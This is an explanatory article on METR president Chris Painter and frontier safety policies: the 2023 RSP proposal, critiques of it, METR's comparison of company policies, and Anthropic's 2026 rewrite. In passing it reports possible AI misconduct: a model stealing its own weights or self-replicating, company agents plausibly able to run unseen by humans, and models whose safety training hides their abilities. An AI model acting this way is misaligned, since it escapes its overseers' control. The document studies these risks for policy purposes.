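# Chris Painter of METR on frontier safety policies and responsible scaling commitments

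## Painter's background and the 2023 proposal for responsible scaling policies

Chris Painter is the president of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Most of his public work concerns what AI companies should promise in advance to do if one of their models turns out to be able to cause a catastrophe. Since about 2023 he has helped companies write these promises into frontier safety policies, which are published protocols setting out which AI capabilities would require which safeguards. ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time.) Such a policy was originally called a "responsible scaling policy", or RSP, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, still uses that name for its own.

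Painter worked earlier on machine learning for medicine and biotechnology, and then held a technology and national security fellowship at the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to METR's staff page *Chris Painter*. In a February 2025 security conference talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), he said he had led METR's policy team for "about the last two-ish years", so he must have started around the beginning of 2023. He was policy director at the time of the talk. By April 2026 he was president, the title the hosts used to introduce him in *Measuring Machine Intelligence with Chris Painter* (2026), a podcast episode from the think tank American Compass. He is also an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, according to CNAS's *Chris Painter*.

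METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies the most advanced AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It began as ARC Evals, part of another nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name when it became independent in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*.

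### How the proposal works

METR, then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* on 26 September 2023, shortly after Anthropic released the first such policy. Painter's known contribution was to the wording. The acknowledgements credit him and Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, for "help with framing and language". They credit Paul Christiano, the researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, for "much of the intellectual content and design". Painter's 2025 account is consistent with this. He said METR developed the idea in early 2023 with input from Christiano and other advisers.

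A responsible scaling policy (RSP) aims to keep a company's protective measures ahead of whatever its models can do. The company names a dangerous capability and sets a capability threshold, the level of that capability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. It also has to state what those safeguards are. To know whether a model has reached the threshold, the company needs a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. It has to run this test often enough to get an early warning. If a model reaches the threshold and the company can't improve its safeguards quickly, it pauses further work on capabilities until the safeguards catch up.

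Together, these elements form an if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if our model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place or stop". METR also wanted each policy to explain how outsiders could check that the company was keeping its promises, and how the company would avoid changing the policy hastily or secretly. It hoped for eventual third-party assessment, in which people outside a company examine its models, safeguards or risk claims.

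The standard example is biological weapons. Someone with enough expertise could probably build one today, and the worry is that a language model could give that expertise to people who lack it. A threshold for this risk has to be specific enough to test. ARC Evals suggested setting it at the point where, with the model's help, most people with any life sciences degree could do about as well as people with specialised PhDs can do without AI. Campos (2023) quotes this threshold to criticise it in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*.

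If a company's tests show that a new model has reached this level, the company needs two things under METR's example. First, it must prevent users from getting the model's help with a weapon, by making the model refuse, monitoring what people ask, or restricting who can use it. Second, nobody should be able to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief with the weights could run a private copy and train the refusals away. Painter describes these two concerns as the front door and the back door.

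If the company can't secure the front door, it must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it can't secure the back door, it must protect the weights as well as it can and avoid building more models with such abilities until its security is good enough. If it secures both, it can keep selling the model, which matters because the same knowledge of biology is useful for medical research.

If the model falls short of the threshold, the policy requires nothing extra. The company then justifies continuing with an inability argument, the claim that a model is safe because tests show it cannot yet do the dangerous thing. This argument depends heavily on the quality of the tests, since with a bad test a model could cross the threshold without the company knowing.

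METR's second example was a model that could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles on the internet. Such a model would require very strong information security, because a thief or the model itself might get the weights out. METR also described more advanced abilities that no existing safeguard could handle, such as AI R&D automation (using AI systems to do the research that produces better ones) and the potential to cause human extinction. For these, it wrote, a policy might commit the company to an indefinite pause.

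### Why METR thought companies and critics could both accept it

People disagree widely about when, or whether, AI will become dangerous, but they can still agree on an if-then policy. Painter argued in 2025 that people who think the dangerous capabilities are far away, or "just generically BS", have no reason to object, because if they are right, the conditions will never be met and the policy will place no burden on them. The company will also have already thought about its response if they turn out to be wrong.

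This is a good argument, but it leaves out some difficulties. Someone has to build and run the tests, and a false alarm would impose a pause on a company whose model was harmless. The argument also does less to answer people on the other side, who think companies should stop now and that the tests can't be trusted. Much of the criticism in 2023 came from them.

Painter also said that managers tend to see the people who make models more capable as "the lifeblood of our organization" and the security and safety teams as nice to have. He argued that an if-then commitment gives managers a commercial reason to hire security staff now, because weak security could one day delay the next model. He said he had seen companies do this, but he gave no names or figures, so it's hard to know how large the effect is. He was in a position to notice, though, because METR's policy team advises many of these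 companies directly.

### What METR admitted, and when

METR now states near the top of the proposal that it expects voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI" and that it doesn't intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation. It added this passage when it rewrote the paragraph on 26 October 2023, a month after publication. METR explained in a footnote that some readers had worried the proposal could be misread as saying that RSPs could replace regulation, or that a conditional pause was as good as an immediate one, if the world could achieve an immediate pause globally and reliably.

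*ARC Evals: Responsible Scaling Policies* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), a repost on the forum LessWrong, preserves the September wording, which differs noticeably in tone from the October version. In September the group called RSPs "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who want a moratorium and people who think it is too early to worry. It also wrote that adopting an RSP should be a strong and reliable signal that a developer "will in fact identify when it's too dangerous to keep scaling". In October it wrote that an RSP "should ideally be" such a signal, and only of how likely the developer is to notice the danger.

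METR saw RSPs as practice for regulation. It hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, that outsiders would compare and criticize the policies, and that companies would work out the logistics by running the tests. Governments could then adopt the practices that worked and hire the people who had used them. METR added that regulators would probably want higher standards than companies set for themselves.

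METR listed other weaknesses too. The science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new, and METR couldn't promise tests that would catch real dangers without constant false alarms. Careful companies might also slow down while careless ones raced ahead. For this case, METR suggested an escape clause that would let a company continue past its own limits, under stated conditions, when it thinks stopping would make the world less safe.

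### The objection to the name

Critics objected to the word "responsible" almost immediately. In the dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Habryka and Greenblatt (2023) debated what the phrase assumes. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought it falsely implied, among other things, that "it is clearly possible to scale responsibly" and that an AI company should keep scaling by default. He quoted James Payor, who thought "AGI Scaling Policy" would be more honest. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can.) Payor thought the assumptions in the name were "seemingly deliberately there to make it harder to coordinate an AI stop".

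Simeon Campos, who works on AI standards, wrote that if experts can't rule out a 1% chance of extinction from a system, "catastrophic scaling" would be a better term than "responsible scaling". He proposed "Voluntary Safety Commitments". Habryka preferred "Conditional Pause Commitments", because it would push companies to state plainly when they would stop and when they would start again. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who has since joined METR's staff, agreed that this name was better but pointed out that it leaves out safeguards, even though the conditions for a pause depend on which safeguards a company already has.

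The defenders mostly conceded the criticism of the name. Greenblatt accepted that it "invokes false stuff", though he didn't think this mattered much. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, agreed that people could reasonably refuse to call a 1% risk of extinction responsible, and that the name might be wrong. His only argument for the name was that a company claiming to act responsibly invites pushback when it can't defend the claim. Painter seems not to have answered any of the 2023 critics in public at the time. By 2025 he was using "frontier safety policy", but he said this was because companies all have different names for these policies, so the change isn't evidence that the critics persuaded him.

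### The charge of safety-washing

A better name would not address the more serious complaint, that these policies let a company look safe while it keeps scaling (often called safety-washing). Campos wrote that the framework "allows overselling while underdelivering". In his account, ARC Evals describes a demanding ideal, and a company then publishes something much weaker under the same name. When anyone complains, defenders reply that this is only version one and that the company will raise its ambitions later. Campos asked for an example of any industry that had done so within five years, and the case he could think of was aviation, where it took decades and many crashes.

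Habryka had a similar worry about Anthropic's policy, which left the tests and safeguards for its higher danger levels to be written later. He called this an IOU. Greenblatt estimated that, if no model reached the level below in the meantime, there was about a 60% chance that Anthropic would write the next level's tests and at least some specific safeguards within two years. Habryka roughly agreed with the number but was bothered by the other 40%, where the policy would have got people "off of Anthropic's back" and then never materialised.

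Campos also objected that the thresholds have no probabilities attached. In other dangerous industries, regulators first decide how much risk is acceptable and then ask companies to show that they are below it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, wants reactor designs whose cores would suffer damage no more than once in 10,000 years. An RSP sets a capability threshold without first defining an acceptable level of risk. For the threshold about people with life sciences degrees, Campos said that "without clear criteria, you can't tell" whether it would be acceptable if only a tenth of them could now build a weapon. He made the same objection to Anthropic's policy, in which the company called a model's escape "unlikely" without indicating whether that meant one in ten or one in a thousand.

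Campos expected the objection that nobody can calculate such probabilities for AI. He pointed out that nuclear engineers in the 1970s also had to estimate rare accidents that they understood poorly, and got better at it by trying. His own figures for AI are weak, though, because they come from asking forecasters and safety researchers around him. Several of them put the yearly chance of extinction from a system at one of Anthropic's higher danger levels above 1%.

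Greenblatt believed that researchers could design a test that would give warning before the chance of disaster passed about 1%. Habryka thought this might hold for a model picked at random, but that a company under an RSP, with billions of dollars or more at stake, would have every reason to build models that get past the test. Greenblatt conceded that deciding when a company may move forward is "very tricky". A commenter under Stein-Perlman's repost wrote that without a breakthrough in understanding, evaluations can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

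The best reply to these criticisms is that a written policy gives people something to criticize. Christiano argued that publishing an RSP creates "a focal point for debate and for pressure to improve". Greenblatt added that a published policy helps employees who want to object or blow the whistle, since they can point to what their company promised. Campos's own essay is decent evidence for this reply, because he couldn't have complained about the word "unlikely" until Anthropic published it.

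That reply doesn't address the missing probabilities, though Christiano did offer some estimates of his own. He thought a very good RSP might cut the risk by a factor of ten, and he put the probability that Anthropic's first threshold was early enough to trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%". But these are guesses by one informed person who had designed much of the scheme, and a regulator couldn't check them any more than it could check "unlikely".

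Painter comes closest to answering this objection in his 2025 talk. He said that a company that makes an if-then commitment comes to see that its safety work is "not just for nice PR", since that work could one day limit how fast it builds models. He also shared much of the critics' fear. He wanted to avoid companies "keeping up the pretense that they have adequately managed risk" when they haven't, and he worried that they would end up making half-hearted arguments that their models lacked capabilities they in fact had. His remedy for safety-washing is outside scrutiny. This seems right, but it means that the objection holds against any policy that nobody outside the company checks.

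### Whether RSPs weaken the case for a pause or a law

Campos expected companies to lobby for the weak version of RSPs by arguing that a pause was unrealistic. He thought policymakers would struggle to tell a strong policy from a weak one, because the difference is in the details. They would like the weak one because it offers safety without giving up any progress. He wanted every RSP to open with a disclaimer that it was not a recommendation for public policy. A commenter under Christiano's post went further and wrote that RSPs "support regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would write its own rules.

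Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic, criticized the pause campaigners in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He welcomed their pressure but complained that they lacked "any sort of coherent policy position", whereas he saw RSPs as a concrete proposal and a necessary first step. Christiano was more sympathetic to a pause. He wrote that a global, lasting and enforced pause that also covered computer chip production would reduce the risk further than RSPs could, and that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. But he didn't want a pause to be the only option considered, because it would have significant downsides and he thought it unlikely to happen without clearer evidence of danger.

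Christiano believed that RSPs would make good regulation easier to pass, and wrote that he would have "significant reservations" about them otherwise. He admitted that he was no expert on this and was relying partly on the impressions of people who were. A defender replying under Campos's essay thought that the effect on regulation was the real disagreement, and that Campos had given it one small paragraph. The defender argued that if AI keeps growing in economic importance, lawmakers will get many chances to improve on a weak first law. Campos thought there was very little time before the risks rose, in which case a weak first law might be the only one. Neither had much evidence, and the choice between their views depends mostly on how soon one expects dangerous systems.

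After METR's October edit, nobody could fairly accuse the group of offering RSPs as a replacement for regulation, though critics could still complain that it should have been clearer in September, when the idea was first getting attention. The edit can't determine what lawmakers will do with the idea, since a company that wants a weak law can quote the policy and leave out the caveat.

In 2025, someone who worked for the British government asked Painter what companies should ask the state to do in an emergency. He declined to give a list. He said companies had designed their safety frameworks as voluntary commitments, and he didn't want governments to be too influenced by what companies had been willing to volunteer. He said governments could "go harder on the companies than the companies would go on themselves".

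## METR's comparison of company policies after the Seoul summit

When METR proposed responsible scaling policies in September 2023, only Anthropic had published one. By May 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own. At the AI Seoul Summit that month, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had promised to publish similar policies.

### What the companies promised, and who delivered

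The Seoul promise was close to an if-then commitment. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which the severe risks from a model would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and to explain how it would keep risks below them. If no safeguard could keep the risks below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Each company also agreed to publish its thresholds and plans in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

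The full text, which the policy archive AGORA preserves in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also let companies define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk or existing safeguards. Companies could keep details private if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. The commitments were voluntary, with no named enforcer.

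The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows that officials added new signatories on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline. Going by the lists of names, the four new companies were 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia.

METR keeps a public index of the signatories' policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. As of December 2025, it listed twelve, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR put IBM and Samsung in neither group, because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework was about AI that runs on its devices.

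*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) is stricter and says that eight of the twenty companies broke their promise, including all three Chinese signatories and presumably IBM and Samsung. On either count, many companies still had not published a document ten months after it was due, though this was the easiest part of what they had promised.

### Painter's part in *Common Elements*

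METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares the companies' policies by their shared elements. It explains why each element matters and quotes the relevant passages from each company side by side.

METR signs the document as an organisation and names no individual authors. Painter was leading METR's policy team when the first edition came out, and in February 2025 he called it "a document that we put out last year". He was therefore probably responsible for it in some sense, but there is no public evidence of which parts he wrote, if any. METR says more generally that he "helped shape industry Frontier Safety Policies". It would be a mistake to read the document's wording as his personal opinion, especially since it contains few opinions.

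Painter's talk suggests why METR thought the comparison would be useful. He said that big companies already know a great deal about information security from years of protecting things like email from foreign states. He said they want METR to tell them "what is common in the commitments that other companies are making".

### The nine elements

The table gives the number of policies, out of twelve, in which METR found each element in March and December 2025.

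| Element | March | December | Missing in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Security of model weights | 11 | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment safeguards | 11 | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing for full capabilities | 7 | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
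| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | none |
| Updating the policy | 12 | 12 | none |

The companies' capability thresholds are most similar for biological weapons. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives Anthropic's threshold as a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such a weapon, though Anthropic has since replaced that version of its policy. OpenAI's threshold is a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Amazon's is a model that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. All three describe roughly the same danger, but Amazon's wording seems to require more from the model.

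The policies agree less about cyberattacks. The threshold set by Magic, a coding company, includes a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new software vulnerabilities or break critical infrastructure. Anthropic had no cyber threshold and promised only to keep assessing the risk.

METR also counts xAI as having thresholds, which seems generous. For biology and chemistry, xAI requires its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. This measures how well the model refuses, so a model with all the information needed to make a weapon could still pass, even though a capability threshold is supposed to identify such a model.

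**Security of model weights.** Many companies use a scale from the think tank RAND that ranks security by the attackers it can stop. Level 2 should stop most opportunistic professionals, level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 should stop most standard operations by the best state-level hackers. Google DeepMind recommends level 2 for a model that helps with weapons or cyberattacks and level 4 for one that can fully automate AI research. But it adds that the whole field must adopt level 4 together, so it is unclear what Google would do alone. Meta's strictest tier calls for protection against hacking as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which allows Meta to choose weaker security because of cost.

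Every policy includes deployment safeguards. Anthropic's policy required it to show, by having experts attack its system, that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help from it. Cohere lists blocklists, filters and human review but sets no standard they have to meet. One of xAI's measures against losing control of a model is an instruction telling the model not to deceive its user, which depends on the model following the instruction.

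**Conditions for halting.** METR separates halting deployment from halting development, and the distinction matters because thieves can steal an unreleased model. Microsoft promises to "pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, and to resume only when it can. Amazon promises not to deploy such a model but doesn't promise to stop development. Nvidia mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" without explaining when a pause would be necessary, and METR counts this as a condition for halting.

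The effect of even a firm condition depends on who applies it. OpenAI says in its policy that it won't deploy a model above its "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, but the policy also lets the company's leadership make all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks".

A careless test can make a model look weaker than it is. For example, the model may refuse to answer, but an attacker could train it not to refuse. Seven companies therefore promise to try to draw out everything their models can do. Anthropic promised to test models without safety training that might hide their abilities. OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse, and treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Google DeepMind says only that it seeks to give the model suitable tools.

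The schedules differ as well. Naver aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. G42, based in Abu Dhabi, presumes its model is below the threshold if it does worse on public tests than another company's model that evaluators have definitely found to be below it. This saves effort, and it is sensible for a company behind the frontier as long as the other company's tests were good.

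All twelve policies include provisions for accountability and updates, but these vary so much that the count is not very informative. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its own procedures, but not of whether those procedures had improved safety. Cohere's chief scientist has the final say on whether a product is ready. Anthropic required board approval and a public log of changes for updates to its policy, while Naver says only that it will keep updating its framework.

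### What changed between editions

The first edition, in August 2024, covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and had eight elements. METR revised it that November, and its announcement of the revision describes the same three policies. The March 2025 edition expanded the comparison to twelve policies and split halting into two elements. The December 2025 edition used newer versions of some policies and quoted matching passages from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and from SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

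METR's description of the danger changed too. In August 2024 it wrote that language models gave no substantial help with biological weapons beyond what a search engine could. By March 2025 it had dropped that claim and quoted OpenAI's finding that some models, before safeguards, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

Four totals in the table rise between March and December, but some of the increase probably isn't progress. METR's index shows a later version of xAI's policy, which accounts for two of the five new entries. The other three belong to Cohere and Nvidia, and the index shows no revision for either company. METR most likely reread the same documents and judged them more generously.

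The table also can't show when a company has weakened a commitment. In the August 2024 edition, Anthropic was to test for improvements from fine-tuning and better tools every three months. In the version of its policy covered by the December 2025 edition, the interval was six months. Google DeepMind had aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months of fine-tuning. It later replaced these numbers with a further risk assessment whenever a model has "meaningful new capabilities" or performs materially better. OpenAI had said that independent third parties would audit its evaluations. Its later policy offers outside testing if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it, and "when available and feasible".

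METR's count includes all three companies in these rows in both 2025 editions. Some of the changes may be justified, since a fixed schedule can waste effort on models that have barely improved. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) also found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. They point out that outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision is sensible or a retreat without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

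### Painter's case for the policies

On 9 February 2025, the day before the Paris summit, Painter made three claims about why the policies help. Companies were still rushing to publish theirs at the time. The academic assessments support one of his claims better than the other two.

One claim was that the policies let people sidestep their disagreement about how soon AI will become dangerous. This works only if people can agree on whether a model has reached the threshold. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews researchers' criticisms of the early policies, starting with vagueness. One example is OpenAI's original phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which reasonable observers could interpret differently. Wording like this postpones the argument until a model is close to the threshold, when the company has a product to sell. Painter's experience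 hints at this. He said companies often ask METR whether the tests measure any added danger, or only show that a model can do what people could already do with Google.

Painter also claimed that the policies lead companies to hire more safety and security staff. Stelling and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps such as pausing, and often leave it unclear who makes the final decision. A manager who can waive a limit has less reason to hire people to meet it. Painter could still be right about what he saw, and a company might hire security staff to avoid the embarrassment of waiving a limit, but nobody seems to have measured the policies' effect on hiring.

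The best-supported claim is that the policies let outsiders compare companies. Painter called them a "pseudo-standard" for comparing the safety and security plans of "otherwise very different companies". Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a reason for each score. They could hardly have done this if the companies had kept their plans private.

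The companies scored poorly, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

One reason to be careful with these numbers is that Simeon Campos, who attacked responsible scaling policies in 2023, co-wrote the study and helped write the framework its criteria follow. A low score therefore partly means that a company didn't do what Campos thinks it should. It is harder to dismiss the study's finding that a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. So companies are leaving out measures that at least one of their competitors has already put in writing.

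Pistillo also reports that critics say the policies differ too much in structure for anyone to check one against another. Outsiders can see that Google and OpenAI both have a threshold for biological weapons, but it's much harder to work out which company would stop first.

### The company with thirty employees

Painter also said that as companies get closer to their thresholds, they increasingly ask METR whether the security requirements are "actually commercially viable". He thought this mattered most for startups, since some companies have reached the frontier of AI research with fewer than thirty employees. Someone told him that they might have to move their entire team of thirty to security work to meet the requirements.

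This is one remark from an unnamed person, with no cost figures, and a startup has an obvious interest in calling the rules unaffordable. The claim is still plausible, because a company like Microsoft or Amazon can spread the cost of its security teams across many other products, unlike a startup.

This is less clearly a flaw in the policies. If a company can't yet protect a dangerous model's weights, an if-then commitment is supposed to make it halt other work until it can. But the same rule would burden a large competitor much less, which would give small companies a strong reason not to sign up, or to set their thresholds so high that they never reach them.

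Painter asked the security researchers in his audience to make strong protection much cheaper and easier to install, though he admitted that he was no security expert and that this was probably "quite difficult". He didn't suggest lowering the requirements for small companies. METR has written an example policy for companies that haven't reached the frontier, which it offers as an illustration, not a recommendation. The example could save a startup some drafting, but not the greater expense of the security itself.

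### Whether companies do what they wrote

*Common Elements* describes what companies' policies say, and METR doesn't claim that it does more. A note in the December edition calls the document "descriptive, not prescriptive". When METR counts a company under "conditions for halting development", it means that the company's policy contains words to that effect, not that the company has ever halted anything or that anyone has checked whether it should have. METR also advises many of these companies, and a neutral catalogue is easier to publish about one's clients than a ranking. The SaferAI scores also cover only written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues warn may not match what companies do.

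*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) tried to measure how well sixteen companies kept an older set of promises, made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%. The scores don't carry over to the Seoul commitments, which are different promises, but they are a reason not to assume that companies keep the promises they sign.

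Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A violation would be much easier to prove against a company that promised to test every six months than against one that promised to act "as appropriate".

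## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and the limits of voluntary commitments

If-then commitments depend on tests that can show whether a model is dangerous, and on companies stopping when a test shows that it is. In his February 2025 talk, Painter warned that both conditions were getting harder to meet. Models were improving at tasks they had previously failed, and those failures had been the evidence that they were safe. Companies were also asking what to do if stopping would leave the world in more danger. A year later, Anthropic rewrote its responsible scaling policy and gave versions of both problems as its reasons.

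### Why inability arguments stop working

An inability argument needs a test that the model fails. Painter said a company should give a model harder and harder tasks until it fails some, which puts an upper limit on what it can do. He worried that companies could easily drift into exploring a model's abilities and publishing the results without showing where those abilities end. He wanted many more outside researchers to check for this.

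His example of the difficulty was RE-Bench, METR's test of whether AI agents can do AI research. METR tried to write tasks that would take human researchers from top AI companies eight hours, similar to what someone might do on their first day in the job. AI agents given the same tasks did about as well as the humans had in their first two hours.

Painter saw this as bad news, even though the agents were still well short of a full day's work. He reasoned that evaluators could spend months inventing day-long tasks and soon find that models had mastered them too. The test would then no longer rule anything out.

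The RE-Bench result is now out of date, and the problem has become worse. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Haggstrom, in *The situation we are in*, quotes METR as saying that it is "struggling to build benchmarks fast enough". METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents inside major AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start running on a small scale without human knowledge. A company can hardly argue any more that this danger is low because its agents lack the ability.

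Biology has the same problem. When it announced its new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are out by the time they finish. Painter had mentioned laboratory trials in 2025 as the direction biology testing was taking, so the replacement for quick tests has problems too.

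Painter suggested basing some thresholds on other evidence, such as incident reports or how much a company uses AI in its own research. He also thought companies should prepare to assume that a model is dangerous and show that their monitoring and controls would contain it. He expected this to take a lot of work and doubted that companies would move fast enough.

### What the escape clause would demand

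Painter also worried about a company reaching its own limit after others had already passed theirs. He said this question was coming up a lot after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model the month before.

The escape clause in METR's 2023 proposal covers this case, but a company can use it only if it believes the risk from other developers is unacceptably high and has exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company must then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its own scaling is "no longer safe". It also has to keep working with governments on immediate limits for all developers, including itself.

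In Painter's 2025 account, the company must also be open with the public, and it might demonstrate the dangerous capability directly to government officials. He thought the clause still needed work, because nobody had settled what would count as advocating for state intervention, or how much more a company should publish after exceeding its limits. When someone asked what the intervention would be, he mentioned legislation or "some kind of emergency action" but said he was agnostic about the details.

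One questioner took the clause to mean that "if someone else defects, you can defect as well", and asked how probable this was in the next few years. Painter first said "very likely", then settled on "quite likely", and added that he didn't know the probability. He predicted only that developers would feel pressure to break their own limits because someone else was breaking theirs, not that they would give in.

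Painter saw some hope in this situation because governments and the public might know how to solve the problem if several companies said publicly that they were crossing limits they wished everyone would obey. He praised Google for writing, as he remembered it, that it would follow its framework if others did the same. A company that admits this can tell a government that it has already worked out what the rules should be, and that "our only problem is that we're unilateral actors".

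This is a reasonable hope, but it depends on a government that wants to act.

### What version 3 replaced

Anthropic's original policy grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, perhaps the most notable part was a commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever the company's ability to build them "outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures. Anthropic stressed that it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

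Anthropic's commitment to pause was weaker than it sounded. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that a footnote had always contained an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy broadened it to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the commitment was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

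Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the general commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of its industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two lists are similar for basic chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests, and expects to meet the industry standard.

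Anthropic's recommendations for all developers and its own plans differ much more for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends controls that restrain the developer's own staff, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to attempt ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and safeguards, and publish the findings. It says it can't on its own guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

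Two new kinds of document are supposed to make up for the missing pause. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. By April 2026, Anthropic had achieved two fairly modest ones by launching some security research projects and finishing an internal report on its data retention. In a Risk Report, published every three to six months, Anthropic explains how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

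Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor who does have one can contain the risk. It promises no delay in the case that worried Painter, where a careless competitor is close behind. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which it could do without a policy.

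### Anthropic's reasons and Painter's reaction

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, the American political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. On the last point it cited RAND, which wrote that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

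Anthropic could have avoided the problem by defining its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet easily. It said this would undermine the spirit of the policy, and that it preferred to acknowledge the difficulty openly.

Anthropic also claimed some successes for the old policy, saying it had pushed the company to develop more accurate filters against requests for help with weapons. This supports Painter's claim that if-then commitments lead companies to take safety work more seriously, though Anthropic has an interest in saying its policy worked.

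Painter had reviewed a draft of the new policy, so he was not a complete outsider when he gave his reaction to TIME magazine. He found the change understandable, which is not the same as endorsing it, and read it as a sign that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode". The term suggests that there are more safety problems than people can handle, which fits his 2025 warnings about tests and safeguards falling behind.

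### How the rewrite compares with the escape clause

The table compares METR's 2023 clause, with Painter's addition about the public, to version 3.

| | Escape clause | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| When the company may continue past the safety standard | After competitors create unacceptable risk and other remedies fail | By default, outside the two situations above |
| Government | The company tells the authorities that its scaling is no longer safe | No separate warning |
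| Regulation | The company lobbies intensively before and after continuing | Anthropic reports what it did to encourage regulation, if its case rests partly on competitors' risks |
| Employees | The company tells them it is invoking the clause | Regular-clearance staff get the full Risk Report |
| Board | The company tells it | The board must approve the Risk Report if competitors' risks play a major role |
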